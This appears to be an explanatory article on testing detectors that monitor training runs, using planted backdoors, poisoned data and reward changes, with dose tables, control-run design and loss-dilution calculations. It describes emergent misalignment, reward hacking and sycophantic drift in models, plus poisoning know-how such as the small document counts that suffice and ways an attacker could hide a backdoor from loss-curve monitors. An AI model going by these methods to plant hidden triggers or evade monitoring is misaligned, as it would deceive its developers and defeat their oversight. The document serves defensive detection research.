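# Testing training-time detectors on runs with planted backdoors and objective changes

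## What a developmental detector is and why one would plant an event to test it

A developmental detector is a procedure for catching changes in a neural network during training. It consists of a signal, which is a number computed repeatedly as the network trains, and an alarm rule, which turns the signal into a yes or a no. Some AI safety researchers hope that such detectors could reveal a hidden behaviour, or a shift in what a model is optimising for, before the model is deployed. An experimenter can test this by inserting a hidden behaviour into a training run at a chosen step, running the detector over the whole run and seeing when it raises an alarm.

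### Training runs and what can happen in them

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. At each step of training, the training program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones) and changes the weights slightly to lower it. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. A training run can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

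During training, a model's loss usually falls fairly smoothly, but individual abilities can appear suddenly. A transition is a change in a model's behaviour or internal structure that is fast compared with the training around it. For example, language models learn to continue a repeated pattern (predicting C after A B C A B) within a narrow window of training, as attention components called induction heads form inside them. This ability develops in ordinary training without anyone deliberately adding it.

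A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred invented conversations, called poisoned data, to the training data of a customer-service model. In each one, the phrase "silver kettle" comes just before an approved refund. The trained model approves any refund request that contains the phrase, but still handles ordinary complaints properly. An objective change is a change to the loss or the reward during training. For example, a model might get a point for every correct answer during the first 50,000 steps and then, through someone's mistake, for every answer the user says they like. Its answers may drift from accuracy towards flattery while the reward curve keeps climbing.

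### The developmental proposal

The idea of catching such events as they happen owes much to developmental interpretability, a research programme that people from AI alignment and singular learning theory launched in 2023. (Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same function.) The programme studies how a network's parts form during training, whereas most interpretability research examines the finished network. Its founders' working hypothesis was that networks learn enough of what they know in transitions, though not all of it, for transitions to organise the study. They also expected transitions to show up in measurable quantities such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data pin down a model's weights near their current values. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*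 (2026), written from outside the programme, likewise describes training as a sequence of transitions governed by the geometry of the loss landscape, the surface that the loss forms over all possible weight settings.

The hope for safety is that, if structure forms in bursts and a signal responds to them, developers will know when to examine a model closely and perhaps where. In the best case, they could halt the run or intervene as a dangerous capability or a deceptive tendency takes shape. Supporters add that change between transitions is slow enough to extrapolate, but that extrapolation fails at a transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, makes a similar point about testing. If an ability can appear after a little more training, good behaviour at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final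 model.

This chain has gaps. The transitions of singular learning theory concern a probability distribution over weight settings, which can shift abruptly as data accumulate, whereas a training run is a single path through weight space. The founders conjectured that the geometry of the loss landscape ties the two together, and in 2023 they listed this among the things still to check. A score can also jump without a jump in any component. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and the sharp transition came from their sum. Most important here, the hypothesis does not imply that a backdoor forms in a transition at all. An attacker wants the backdoor to disturb the model as little as possible, and could feed it in slowly over the whole run, which would leave no abrupt change to detect.

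*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, makes a broader argument for watching training that does not depend on transitions. It objects to treating a model as fixed and repairing it afterwards. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "female" to users' prompts, which left the model itself biased. Safety fine-tuning (further training, here to make a model refuse harmful requests) is also brittle, and putting a request in the past tense can get around it. The paper calls instead for a science of training that would let researchers predict how a run will turn out, then intervene in a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties.

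Advocates of studying training as well as the finished model draw their best evidence from small cases. In work on memorisation, partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the finished model would memorise. Neurons that respond to a single class of image turned out to harm performance, and later work found that they were left over from early training, though they had once seemed a promising way to understand finished networks. Someone who saw only the final weights could easily have misjudged their role.

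Biderman and colleagues consider the pragmatic objection that models will be deployed before there is a theory, so developers must make do with repairs after training. They grant that repairs are often necessary, but answer that jailbreaks and similar failures keep coming back because developers habitually rely on repairs. The objection has less force against detectors than it seems to, since an alarm can be useful before anyone understands why it works. Biderman and colleagues would not count such an alarm as science, because one can fit a curve to past runs and explain nothing. A developer who wants to stop a bad run might still accept it, provided it keeps working on runs unlike the ones used to build it.

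Backdoors are another reason to monitor training. For some kinds of model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will find. The training history may then be the only place to look for it. Monitoring therefore helps a laboratory that runs its own training and distrusts some of its data, but not someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

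### Noticing a change and identifying a planted one

"The detector caught the backdoor" can mean that the signal moved when the backdoor was planted, or that it moved in a way an ordinary transition would not have moved it, so that a person watching the signal could have told the backdoor from the rest of the model's development. People tend to show only the first and hope that the second is also true. On its own, a spike when the backdoor is planted shows only that the signal responds to change.

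Fine-tuning can move a model's internal activations a long way while producing almost no misaligned behaviour. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned four language models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and fine-tuned fresh copies on harmless answers to the same prompts. At each checkpoint they measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions that stand for traits such as honesty and harmlessness. The harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did in the LLaMA model, and 65% as far in the Qwen model. Yet between 7.4% and 26.4% of answers were misaligned after the dangerous training, compared with under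 0.5% after the harmless training. An alarm based only on the size of the movement would have had little margin for telling the two kinds of training apart.

Nghiem and colleagues did separate the groups, using the pattern across all seven directions. But their monitor had learned that pattern from earlier runs where they had measured misalignment directly. When they removed the harmful-advice datasets and then also the extreme-sports data from the monitor's training data, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. So its ability to identify harm seems to have come largely from earlier harmful examples. A developer who fears an unknown backdoor with an unknown trigger may have no such examples.

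*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a smaller example of this. Its statistic compares the weights of a suspect fine-tuned model with those of clean ones. Two clean models crossed the alarm threshold because the experimenters had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each corrective step). The statistic had detected a real difference in how the models were trained, but not a backdoor. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed both alarms.

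### Why ordinary runs cannot settle it

When a detector raises alarms on an ordinary training run, nobody has a list of what changed in that run to check them against. An alarm that matches no familiar event may be noise, or it may mark a reorganisation that no one has yet described. The absence of an alarm is just as hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that most transitions are too small to show in the overall loss curve, so a smooth stretch of loss is not evidence that nothing happened.

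In practice, researchers take a detector's alarms and look for known events nearby. Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC largely retrospective because people have matched its movements to known events after training finished, but have not yet predicted a transition before it occurred. They say much the same about nearly all the evidence that changes inside a model give early warning of changes in behaviour. Matching after the fact favours the detector, because a long run has many transitions and almost any alarm will fall close to some event. An ordinary run also can't test the harder claim, that a detector can tell a planted change from an ordinary one, because it contains no known planted change.

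*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) deals with the same missing list in image encoders that learn without labels. Nobody knows what such an encoder should hold at each checkpoint when it trains on natural images, so Kakati generated synthetic images from three known factors and measured how well a simple readout could recover those factors from the encoder's features over training. In nine of ten runs at the default settings, recovery rose, then dropped sharply and stayed down while the loss kept falling. The declining runs looked better than the others on most of the label-free signals that practitioners use to judge such encoders. Standard change-point methods, which look for when a series changes its behaviour, also did poorly. The best pairings of signal and method, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm near the start of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also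 raised alarms in some runs that never declined.

Kakati knew what the encoders should have kept, but the declines arose by themselves. Kakati therefore had to estimate the date of each decline from the recovery curve, using a rule fixed after looking at most of the runs. Planting an event removes that step, because the experimenter decides what the event is and when it starts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the same reason for using backdoors to evaluate detectors of unusual mechanisms, which is that the tester knows the anomaly is there. An experiment in *Feature Lottery?* (2026) shows how precisely a signal can date a change, although it planted neither a backdoor nor poisoned data. The experimenters trained an image model normally for two epochs (passes through the data) and then switched off its teacher, a slowly updated copy of the network. A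 signal computed from the network's internal representations jumped within a single batch. Each set-up had only one random seed, so the result is little evidence of how reliable the jump is.

Planted events are a limited test. The experimenter knows the step at which poisoned data or a new reward enters training, but the resulting behaviour may appear much later. Experimenters can also plant only the kinds of event they think of, and a detector that catches an obvious backdoor in every run may still miss a subtle one.

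### Scoring one run

In a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, the experimenter computes the signal every 1,000 steps and mixes poisoned data into the batches from step 60,000 onwards. The trigger starts to work at about step 64,000. The alarm rule fires at steps 22,000 and 63,000.

The alarm at 63,000 is a *hit* because it comes while the planted event is under way. Its *detection delay*, counted from the start of the event, is 3,000 steps, measured only to the nearest 1,000 because that is the interval between readings. Without this alarm, the run would have counted as a *miss*, despite the earlier alarm at 22,000. That earlier alarm is a *false alarm* because no planted event had taken place. An alarm at 59,000 would also have been a false alarm, even though it came only 1,000 steps before the event. Whether an alarm at 95,000 would be a hit depends on how long after the event an alarm still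 counts. The experimenter has to set this limit beforehand, because otherwise any detector that fires often enough will eventually score a hit.

The delay is 3,000 steps, but the alarm came 1,000 steps before the trigger worked, so it would still have given some warning. The point from which delay is measured therefore matters a good deal when reading published results. Nghiem and colleagues measure from the checkpoint at which misaligned behaviour crosses a set level. Of their 24 dangerous runs, the monitor fired before that checkpoint in four, at it in 16 and after it in four. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also reports lead time and false positives for a detector of grokking, the delayed jump in which a small model that has memorised its training examples begins to solve new ones. These jumps also arise without being planted.

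The detector may have raised the false alarm at 22,000 because the model had just learned to continue repeated patterns, which is the kind of change a developmental researcher would want it to detect. Someone hunting for backdoors still has to examine a healthy checkpoint. A control run with the same settings and no poisoned data would probably show the alarm at 22,000 again and nothing at 63,000, which would tie the later alarm to the poison. This comparison would not help a developer in a real run, who has no poison-free run to compare with and sees two spikes that may look the same.

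In the closest published test, Nghiem and colleagues counted misses and false alarms on harmful fine-tuning runs and matched harmless ones, but left deliberately hidden backdoors to future work. No published study appears to have combined events planted at a known training step, signals such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), and a large set of clean runs.

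## Planting an event and dating its arrival

An experimenter testing a detector has to decide what to plant, at which stage of training, in what quantity and on what schedule. These choices affect how much the event changes a signal and how precisely the experimenter can date it.

### The event and the stage of training

A signal that the experimenter computes on ordinary text, where the trigger is absent, can pick up a backdoor only through side effects.

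In emergent misalignment experiments, the experimenter plants narrow harmful material, and a broad change in behaviour may or may not follow. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws, most of them twice with different random seeds. Only seven of the 23 runs produced a model significantly more misaligned than a counterpart trained on secure code, and only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs.

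Switching the reward or loss alters what the model learns from every batch from that step on, so the experimenter knows exactly when the event begins. *Feature Lottery?* planted this kind of event by switching off its image model's teacher.

The stage of training limits what the experimenter can measure. Before safety training, a language model will often continue a harmful request with harmful text even without a trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers shows no effect until developers have taught the model to refuse. For pretraining (the long first stage, on general text), Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, chose behaviours that are abnormal at any stage. The trigger made some of their models produce gibberish and others switch from English to German. For fine-tuning, they could use a backdoor that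 made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests.

Experimenters who plant an event in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, have little published guidance on dose. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack that poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which training on reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) led to misalignment without any harmful content. But Souly and colleagues note that the earlier attacks on the stages after pretraining did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

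### Dose and schedule

Too small a dose produces no event at all, and too large a dose can produce a different event from the intended one. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, fine-tuned four small language models on batches with different shares of poisoned examples. In their targeted-refusal attack, the trigger was supposed to make the model refuse harmless requests. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, with standard deviations across runs:

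| Poisoned share of the batch | Refusals with the trigger | Refusals without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 56.4% ± 30.7 | 7.7% ± 4.0 |
| 25% | 88.1% ± 10.1 | 32.0% ± 21.2 |
| 50% | 81.5% ± 8.1 | 59.3% ± 8.7 |
| 75% | 88.6% ± 3.9 | 80.0% ± 11.0 |

At 10%, results vary so widely that some runs probably gained a working backdoor and others barely gained one. If a detector stayed silent in half of those runs, it might have missed half the events, or the silent runs might have contained little to detect. Above 25%, the trigger's effect barely grows, while refusals without the trigger climb to 80%. By then the model refuses most requests of any kind, so a signal that appears there reflects a broad change in behaviour.

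The same dose also affects models differently. At 75%, Falcon3-1B refused 75.0% of requests with the trigger and only 15.4% without it, so it still had a backdoor. At 10%, attack success in the three models other than Llama-3.2-1B ranged from 15.7% to 42.7%. The same researchers tried a jailbreaking attack, meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared. At 10%, its success rate on Llama-3.2-1B was 18.4% with the trigger and 14.6% without, so the model hardly had a backdoor.

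Seddik and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, so a larger poisoned share also meant more poisoned examples, and we can't tell from their results which of the two matters. Souly and colleagues separated the share from the number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

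A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens whatever the size of the model. Their share of the training data fell as the models grew:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

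The researchers measured the backdoor by having each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and gibberish scores very high.) They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

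In experiments that needed less compute, they resumed training a public model, Pythia-6.9B, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, with poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, at different learning rates, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success varied between 20 and 90. So anyone who compares detectors across experiments needs the count, the share and the learning rate. The share affects how visible the event is, since a few hundred documents among billions of tokens hardly change the average loss. Whether an event happens at all depends more on the count.

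Scattering poison evenly through a run resembles what an attacker who plants documents on the web would achieve, but it gives the event no clear start. With 250 documents, the first arrives on average when the run is 0.4% complete, which leaves almost no clean stretch of the same run for comparison. Resuming from a checkpoint and then adding poison gives a sharp start. Souly and colleagues did this at three points in Pythia's 143,000-batch run, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and fed the model ten fully poisoned batches. With the learning rate held equal, the backdoor was strong after four batches at all three points. This is convenient for testing detectors, but few people expect an attacker to control whole batches, and Souly and colleagues regard many poisoned samples per batch as unrealistic. Concentrated poison is probably also easier to detect.

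A planted event can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, attack success slowly declined, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. An experimenter who tests for the backdoor only at the end of a run may therefore miss a trigger that worked for a while and then decayed.

### One event, three dates

An experimenter who writes "the backdoor arrived at step 60,000" could mean that this is when the poisoned data entered training, when the weights changed, or when the model first showed the behaviour.

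The easiest date to establish is when the poisoned data enters training, at least when the schedule has a sharp start. The weights change at the first update that includes poisoned data, but they change at every other update too. To isolate the change the event caused, the experimenter needs a copy trained without it, as in Seddik and colleagues' auditing method, which repeats a training step on the declared data and compares the resulting weights. The date when the behaviour appears depends on how and how often the experimenter tests for it, and on what level counts as present.

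The gap between these dates can be long. The failed attacks suggest that 100 poisoned documents are too few at any point in a run. If so, the trigger in a run with 250 evenly scattered documents should not start to work until about 40% of training has passed. For the 13-billion-weight model, that is roughly 100 billion tokens after the first poisoned document. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers may not be measurable until a separate, later stage of training.

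Schreiber and Goldstein's runs show how much a detector's score depends on the date chosen for the event's arrival. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code in about 40 update steps, saving roughly eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint they measured how far the model had learned to write insecure code, and separately how misaligned its answers were on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as power and harm. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had completed an average of 93% of its learning of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, with a range of 75% to 100%.

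One of those runs used Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. The insecure code entered training at the first step, and the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was step 24 of 40, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task. A detector that raised an alarm at step 10 would be ten steps late counting from the entry of the data, but would give at least 14 steps of warning before misalignment appeared. If only alarms after the misalignment appears counted as hits, the same alarm would be a false positive. In the second run of the same model, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment was step 12, which would cut the warning to about two steps.

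An alarm at step 10 would also come while the model was learning to write insecure code, so its timing couldn't show whether the detector had responded to an early stage of the misalignment or only to the model learning that skill.

The date when the behaviour began is an estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein started at the last checkpoint and worked backwards until they found one where the insecure-code model was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. A difference that fails a significance test may still be real, so a larger set of questions would probably have put the onset earlier in some runs. A chance result at one late checkpoint could also have made the estimate later.

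The measured arrival of an event also depends on which behaviour the experimenter tests. In the second Qwen3-235B run, misalignment appeared after step 12, but scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, did not drop until step 36. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness began to fail first, after step 3, when the model had learned 6% of the task, and misalignment appeared only after step 36.

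The gap is not always long, either. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the learning. They attribute this to the material being much closer to the test questions, which also ask about safety and harm. The same detector, if it responded to task learning, would look like a good early-warning system on insecure code and a mediocre one on medical advice.

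Which date to use depends on what the detector is for. The delay should run from when the data enters training if the goal is to catch tampering, and from when the behaviour appears if the goal is to stop a run before the model turns harmful. Nghiem and colleagues counted from the behaviour. If they had counted from the first dangerous example, which entered at the start of fine-tuning, all their alarms would have been late. Reporting all the dates lets readers calculate the delay for either purpose.

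Some planted events never produce the behaviour they were meant to cause, so there is no arrival to date. In 16 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 runs, the training data included insecure code but misalignment never appeared. A detector that raises no alarm in such a run has missed a change in the data but has not missed any misalignment. Evaluators should decide whether to count these runs as misses, exclude them or treat them as extra controls before looking at the alarms, because the choice affects the hit rate.

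### Matched runs and sham runs

An alarm that follows a planted event may have another cause. The experimenter can check this with a matched run, like the control run in the 100,000-step example. If the detector raises an alarm at the same step in that run, the cause is something the two runs share, such as a cut in the learning rate or an ordinary transition that would have happened anyway. When the experimenter plants the event by resuming from a checkpoint, the matched run should resume from the same checkpoint, because restarting can itself disturb training. Souly and colleagues, for instance, had to change how they processed each batch to suit their own computers.

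A sham run tests whether the detector responds to any new material, which the matched run leaves open. At the step where the planted run receives harmful or poisoned data, the sham run receives the same amount of harmless new data in the same format and on the same schedule. If the detector raises an alarm in both runs, it is responding to a change in the data and cannot tell a harmful change from a harmless one. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code runs and Nghiem and colleagues' harmless sports-advice runs are both sham runs.

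The choice of control can change the measured size of an effect. GPT-4o answered 75.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly before any fine-tuning and 63.5% after training on insecure code, a drop of 12 points. But the sham run, which trained the model on secure code, raised the score to 83.0%, so the drop relative to that run was 19.5 points. Schreiber and Goldstein use the larger figure because it isolates the effect of the insecure content. The smaller figure is more useful for measuring how much worse the deployed model became.

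Controls can also reverse a conclusion, such as that a backdoor damaged a model's abilities. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. The poison clearly does not explain the fall, because a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%. Apparently, both models became worse at answering with a letter because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. Each model was tested on only 100 questions, so the size of the gap between them is only roughly known.

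For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of planted backdoors with controls among these studies. They fine-tuned backdoors into six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, producing about 800 backdoored models. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and disparaging a named public figure. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most cases, and 1% or 5% in the others. The rest was the same instructions without the trigger, paired with proper answers, and ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. For every configuration, the researchers trained a clean control on everything except the poisoned examples.

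That control is closer to a matched run than to a sham, because it received fewer examples than the backdoored model and nothing in place of the missing ones. A sham for a trigger backdoor could include the trigger phrase in the same number of examples but leave the answers normal. This would show whether a signal responds to the unfamiliar phrase or to the behaviour attached to it. A sham for a changed reward could multiply the old reward by a constant, which disturbs training in a similar way but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

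One control run of each kind is not enough, because random seeds make a large difference. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed but not with the other. A single planted run and a single control can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the event.

### How realistic a planted event is

Results from planted events carry over to real ones only if both leave similar traces, and there is evidence that planted events often leave larger traces. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, backdoored models stayed, on average, within about 2.5% of their clean controls across four standard benchmarks. On TruthfulQA alone, individual models differed from their controls by as much as 10%. Anti-refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA score, while backdoors that made the model negative about a topic or person raised it. Some of that shift may come from extra examples the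 controls lacked. In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning does not confine the change to inputs with the trigger.

Other side effects were larger. The models became easier to jailbreak in general. When the researchers attached thousands of random strings to harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the typical string got a harmful answer 53% of the time. Some backdoors also activated on phrases other than their triggers. Models trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success of up to 97%. Other backdoors worked poorly in some models. The strongest negative-tone backdoor worked 85% of the time in one 4-billion-weight model, but 5% in a 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 70-billion-weight one.

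A detector tested on such models could score well by detecting that the model refuses less often in general, which a careful attacker would try to avoid. Hughes and colleagues argue that developers would probably never deploy a model with side effects like these, since ordinary checks would expose it. They still consider simple backdoors a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them is likely to fail on better ones. Success on simple backdoors is much weaker evidence that a defence will work on better ones.

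Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors under a constraint meant to keep the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs close to the original's. The refusal backdoors mostly failed to take hold, with average attack success of about 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint. The negative-tone backdoors still worked in the smaller models. So the large traces are avoidable, though hiding them can prevent the backdoor from taking hold.

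Backdoors planted in pretraining may disturb a model less. Souly and colleagues trained one Pythia model on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on clean data, and its accuracy on eight benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. TruthfulQA, where the fine-tuned models had shown the biggest shifts, was not among the eight. The backdoor made the model switch languages, which has less to do with refusals or truthfulness than the behaviours in ToxScreen.

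Interpretability researchers have a similar problem with model organisms, models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour as a stand-in for one that arises by itself. They usually make them by fine-tuning an existing model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training leaves traces an investigator can read by comparing the model's internal activations with the original's. Emergent misalignment partly avoids this problem because the broad misbehaviour isn't written into the training data, but the data that cause it are just as narrow.

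*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds that the size of the trace depends on how researchers make the organism. It compares models that were given the same quirks, at equal strength, by different training methods. The performance of an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, varied substantially from one training method to another. The paper concludes that tests on narrowly fine-tuned models seem to give an optimistic picture of interpretability methods. In response to this line of work, *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes judging organisms on criteria besides behaviour, including whether their activations and written reasoning look natural, and training them against several such criteria at once.

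These studies examined finished models, and none measured a signal during training. But if equally strong behaviours can leave very different traces, a detector's hit rate on backdoors planted by one method is a poor guide to its hit rate on others. An experimenter could plant the same behaviour by several methods, adjust the doses until attack success is equal, and report the hit rate for each method separately. A detector that catches only the versions with unnatural activations has probably learned to recognise signs of the planting.

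## Loss curves and gradients as signals

A detector that uses the training loss or the gradient adds almost no computation, because the training program already computes both at every step. The gradient is the list of slopes that the program uses to change each weight. However, the loss and gradient are both averaged over a batch, so a small amount of poisoned data may change them too little to detect.

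### Finding a kink

A kink is a point where a loss curve changes slope sharply, for instance where a slow decline turns steep. One way to find it is to fit a straight line to the 1,000 steps before a point and another to the 1,000 steps after, then subtract one slope from the other. The second difference does much the same with only three readings. If L(t) is the loss at step t and Δ is the spacing between readings, the second difference is

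D(t) = [L(t + Δ) − L(t)] − [L(t) − L(t − Δ)]

Suppose the loss is 2.40, 2.38 and 2.36 at steps 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000. It falls by 0.02 each time, so the second difference at step 10,000 is zero. If the last reading were 2.20 instead, the second difference would be −0.16. A large negative value marks the start of a sudden drop, and a large positive value marks where the curve levels off again.

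Second differences amplify noise. If each reading has an independent random error of the same typical size, the error in D is about 2.4 times as large, mostly because the middle reading counts twice. Averaging neighbouring readings or widening Δ reduces the noise, but it also makes the date less precise and can hide a short drop.

A third method is to fit a smooth curve to the run so far, extend it, and track how far new readings fall from it. This residual can reveal a departure too gradual for any second difference to pick up. But it depends on the choice of curve, and a cut in the learning rate will push the loss off the trend even without a backdoor. All of these methods require a threshold for what counts as a kink, and ordinary loss spikes make that threshold harder to set.

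### How dilution hides a backdoor

Suppose that a share p of the training tokens is poisoned. If the average loss is C on the clean tokens and B on the poisoned ones, the loss for the whole mixture is

L = (1 − p) × C + p × B

If the model learns the backdoor while its loss on clean text stays the same, L falls by p times the fall in B.

The calculations below are illustrative and use assumed values for the size of the drop and the level of noise. Language-model losses are in nats, and a drop of 10 nats means the model gives the right token about 22,000 times the probability it gave before.

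In the 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned tokens were 0.00016% of the training data. A drop of 10 nats on those tokens would lower the average loss by 0.000016 nats. The actual drop was probably smaller, because most of each poisoned document was a string of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. A model can do no better on such tokens than spread its probability evenly, which gives a loss of about 12.2 nats, so a 10-nat drop would have to start from a loss above 22.

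If each batch has 1,000 documents and the average loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the batch average varies from step to step by about 0.5/√1,000, or 0.016 nats, which is a thousand times the effect of the backdoor. Averaging over the whole run would not reduce this noise enough. To bring it down to half the size of the effect, the developer would need about 8 million batches before the event and as many after it, but at 2,000 tokens per document, the run of 260 billion tokens has only about 130,000 batches.

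At a dose of 10%, the same drop lowers the average loss by 1 nat, about 60 times the noise. If the loss is 1 nat on clean text and starts at 11 on poisoned text, the average jumps from 1 to 2 nats when the poison enters, then returns to 1 as the model learns the backdoor. Anyone watching the curve would notice this bump, but harmless data that the model found equally unfamiliar would produce the same one, so a sham run is needed to interpret it. If a loss-curve detector succeeded at 10%, the dose in most of Hughes and colleagues' models, that would be very little evidence that it works on poisoned web text, where the effect is about 60,000 times smaller.

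Developers often also watch the loss on a fixed set of held-out text. Using the same text every time removes most of the noise between batches, but if the text contains no poisoned examples, the curve can show only side effects of the poisoning.

A smaller kink does not mean a weaker backdoor either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to produce a backdoor, but that mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format could produce a reliable one. This happened in language models trained towards misalignment and in an image classifier. Their explanation, illustrated with a toy model, is that if every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model may not learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Clean examples show what to do when the trigger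 is absent. They also lower p, so an attacker who adds them could get a stronger backdoor and a smaller kink at the same time.

### Splitting the loss

Averaging the loss over all the training data dilutes the effect of poisoned documents, so a developer can undo some of the dilution by averaging over smaller subsets. Suppose that all 250 poisoned documents came from one website that supplied 0.01% of the training tokens. Poisoned tokens would then make up about 1.6% of the text from that site, and a drop of 10 nats on them would lower the site's average loss by 0.16 nats. A developer who tracked the site separately might be able to see that drop. The harder problem is finding the right split without knowing in advance which data is poisoned.

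*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) proposes Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method that groups examples by how their losses change. It splits the loss by both example and direction in weight space, because one example can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times.

They first tried it on a small transformer with 9 million weights, which they trained for 10,000 steps to add three-digit numbers. They followed the loss on 5,000 output tokens from 1,250 sums that were not in the training set. The method has these steps:

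1. Every 200 steps, find the direction in weight space along which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already collected. This gave 50 directions. Drop any along which the average loss rose over the run, since the model was probably oscillating along them and not learning.
2. For each token and each direction, estimate how much of the change in the token's loss came from movement in that direction. This is roughly the slope of the token's loss along the direction, multiplied by the distance the weights moved. If the slope is 0.5 nats per unit and the weights move 0.2 units downhill, that direction accounts for a drop of 0.1 nats. A small correction allows for curvature.
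3. Add up these changes over training, so that each token has a separate loss curve for each direction.
4. For each direction, discard the tokens whose loss rose along it, which was nearly half of them on average. Use a clustering algorithm to group the remaining tokens by the shape of their curves.
5. Date each token's breakthrough with the second difference, at a spacing of 100 steps. Call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its average date falls after step 1,000, when the overall loss curve had gone flat.

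The formula in the last step needs its sign reversed to find the start of a sudden drop in loss. It picks the step where the second difference is largest, which Kangaslahti and colleagues describe as the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling loss curve the largest positive value comes at the end of the drop. Without the reversal, a drop that began before step 1,000 and ended after it could count as hidden.

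The skill they most wanted to recover was carrying, as when 7 + 5 puts a 1 into the next column. They compared POLCA with simpler ways of splitting the loss:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in each token's loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss change credited to single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
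| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

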